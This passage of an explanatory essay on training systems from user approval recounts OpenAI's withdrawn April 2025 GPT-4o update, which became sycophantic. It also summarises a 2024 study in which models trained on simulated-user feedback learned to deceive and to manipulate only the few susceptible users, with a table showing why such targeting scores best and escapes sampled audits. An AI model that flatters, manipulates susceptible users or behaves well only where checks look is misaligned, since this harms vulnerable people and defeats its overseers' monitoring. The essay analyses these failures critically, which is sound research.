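All these methods assume that if people rated every item, their ratings would be a good target. YouTube doesn't fully accept this. It acknowledged in its 2021 post that people may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but it demotes such videos anyway. A 2025 update to ChatGPT is a more dramatic example of what can go wrong when a system learns from explicit approval.

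OpenAI trained GPT-4o, the underlying language model, partly by having other software score its answers and then making high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update of 25 April added scores based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI had good reason to think the ratings would help, since a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong.

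Users soon complained that the model had become absurdly flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update. The company's early assessment was that several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the new ratings had also weakened the influence of the scores that had kept flattery in check. The ratings were therefore only part of the cause, and we can't tell from this case how much flattery they would have produced alone.

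It does show how a company can miss the problem. Some testers had felt that the model was slightly "off", but users in A/B tests liked it, and OpenAI released it. Those tests included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI was checking the model partly against the same kind of approval it had trained the model to win, which made the testers' doubts the more independent evidence. Meta's survey ratings similarly improved after it trained a model to predict them.

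A thumbs-up for a chatbot's advice is more deliberate than a click, but people give it before they know how the advice turns out. Someone who shows ChatGPT a weak business plan may give its praise a thumbs-up and regret the plan a year later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Experiments suggest that such training can produce more than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users when this won approval. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

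A simple calculation shows why training would favor this. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible to manipulation. Honest answers get approval from 60% of all users, while manipulative answers get approval from 90% of susceptible users and 20% of the rest.

| Who gets manipulative answers | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 60.0% |
| Everyone | 21.4% |
| Only susceptible users | 60.6% |

The model scores best by targeting the susceptible users, so training pushes it to do that. Yet the average rises by only 0.6 points, and a company that checked a random sample of conversations would find that 98% were fine. Williams and colleagues also tried further safety training and using other models to filter out bad answers. These helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The users were simulated, so the experiments show that this can happen, but not how often it does with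 real people.

OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o episode by promising to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. To measure that directly, it would have to ask people about an answer weeks later, when they know whether the advice was good. Fewer would reply, and many would have forgotten the conversation.
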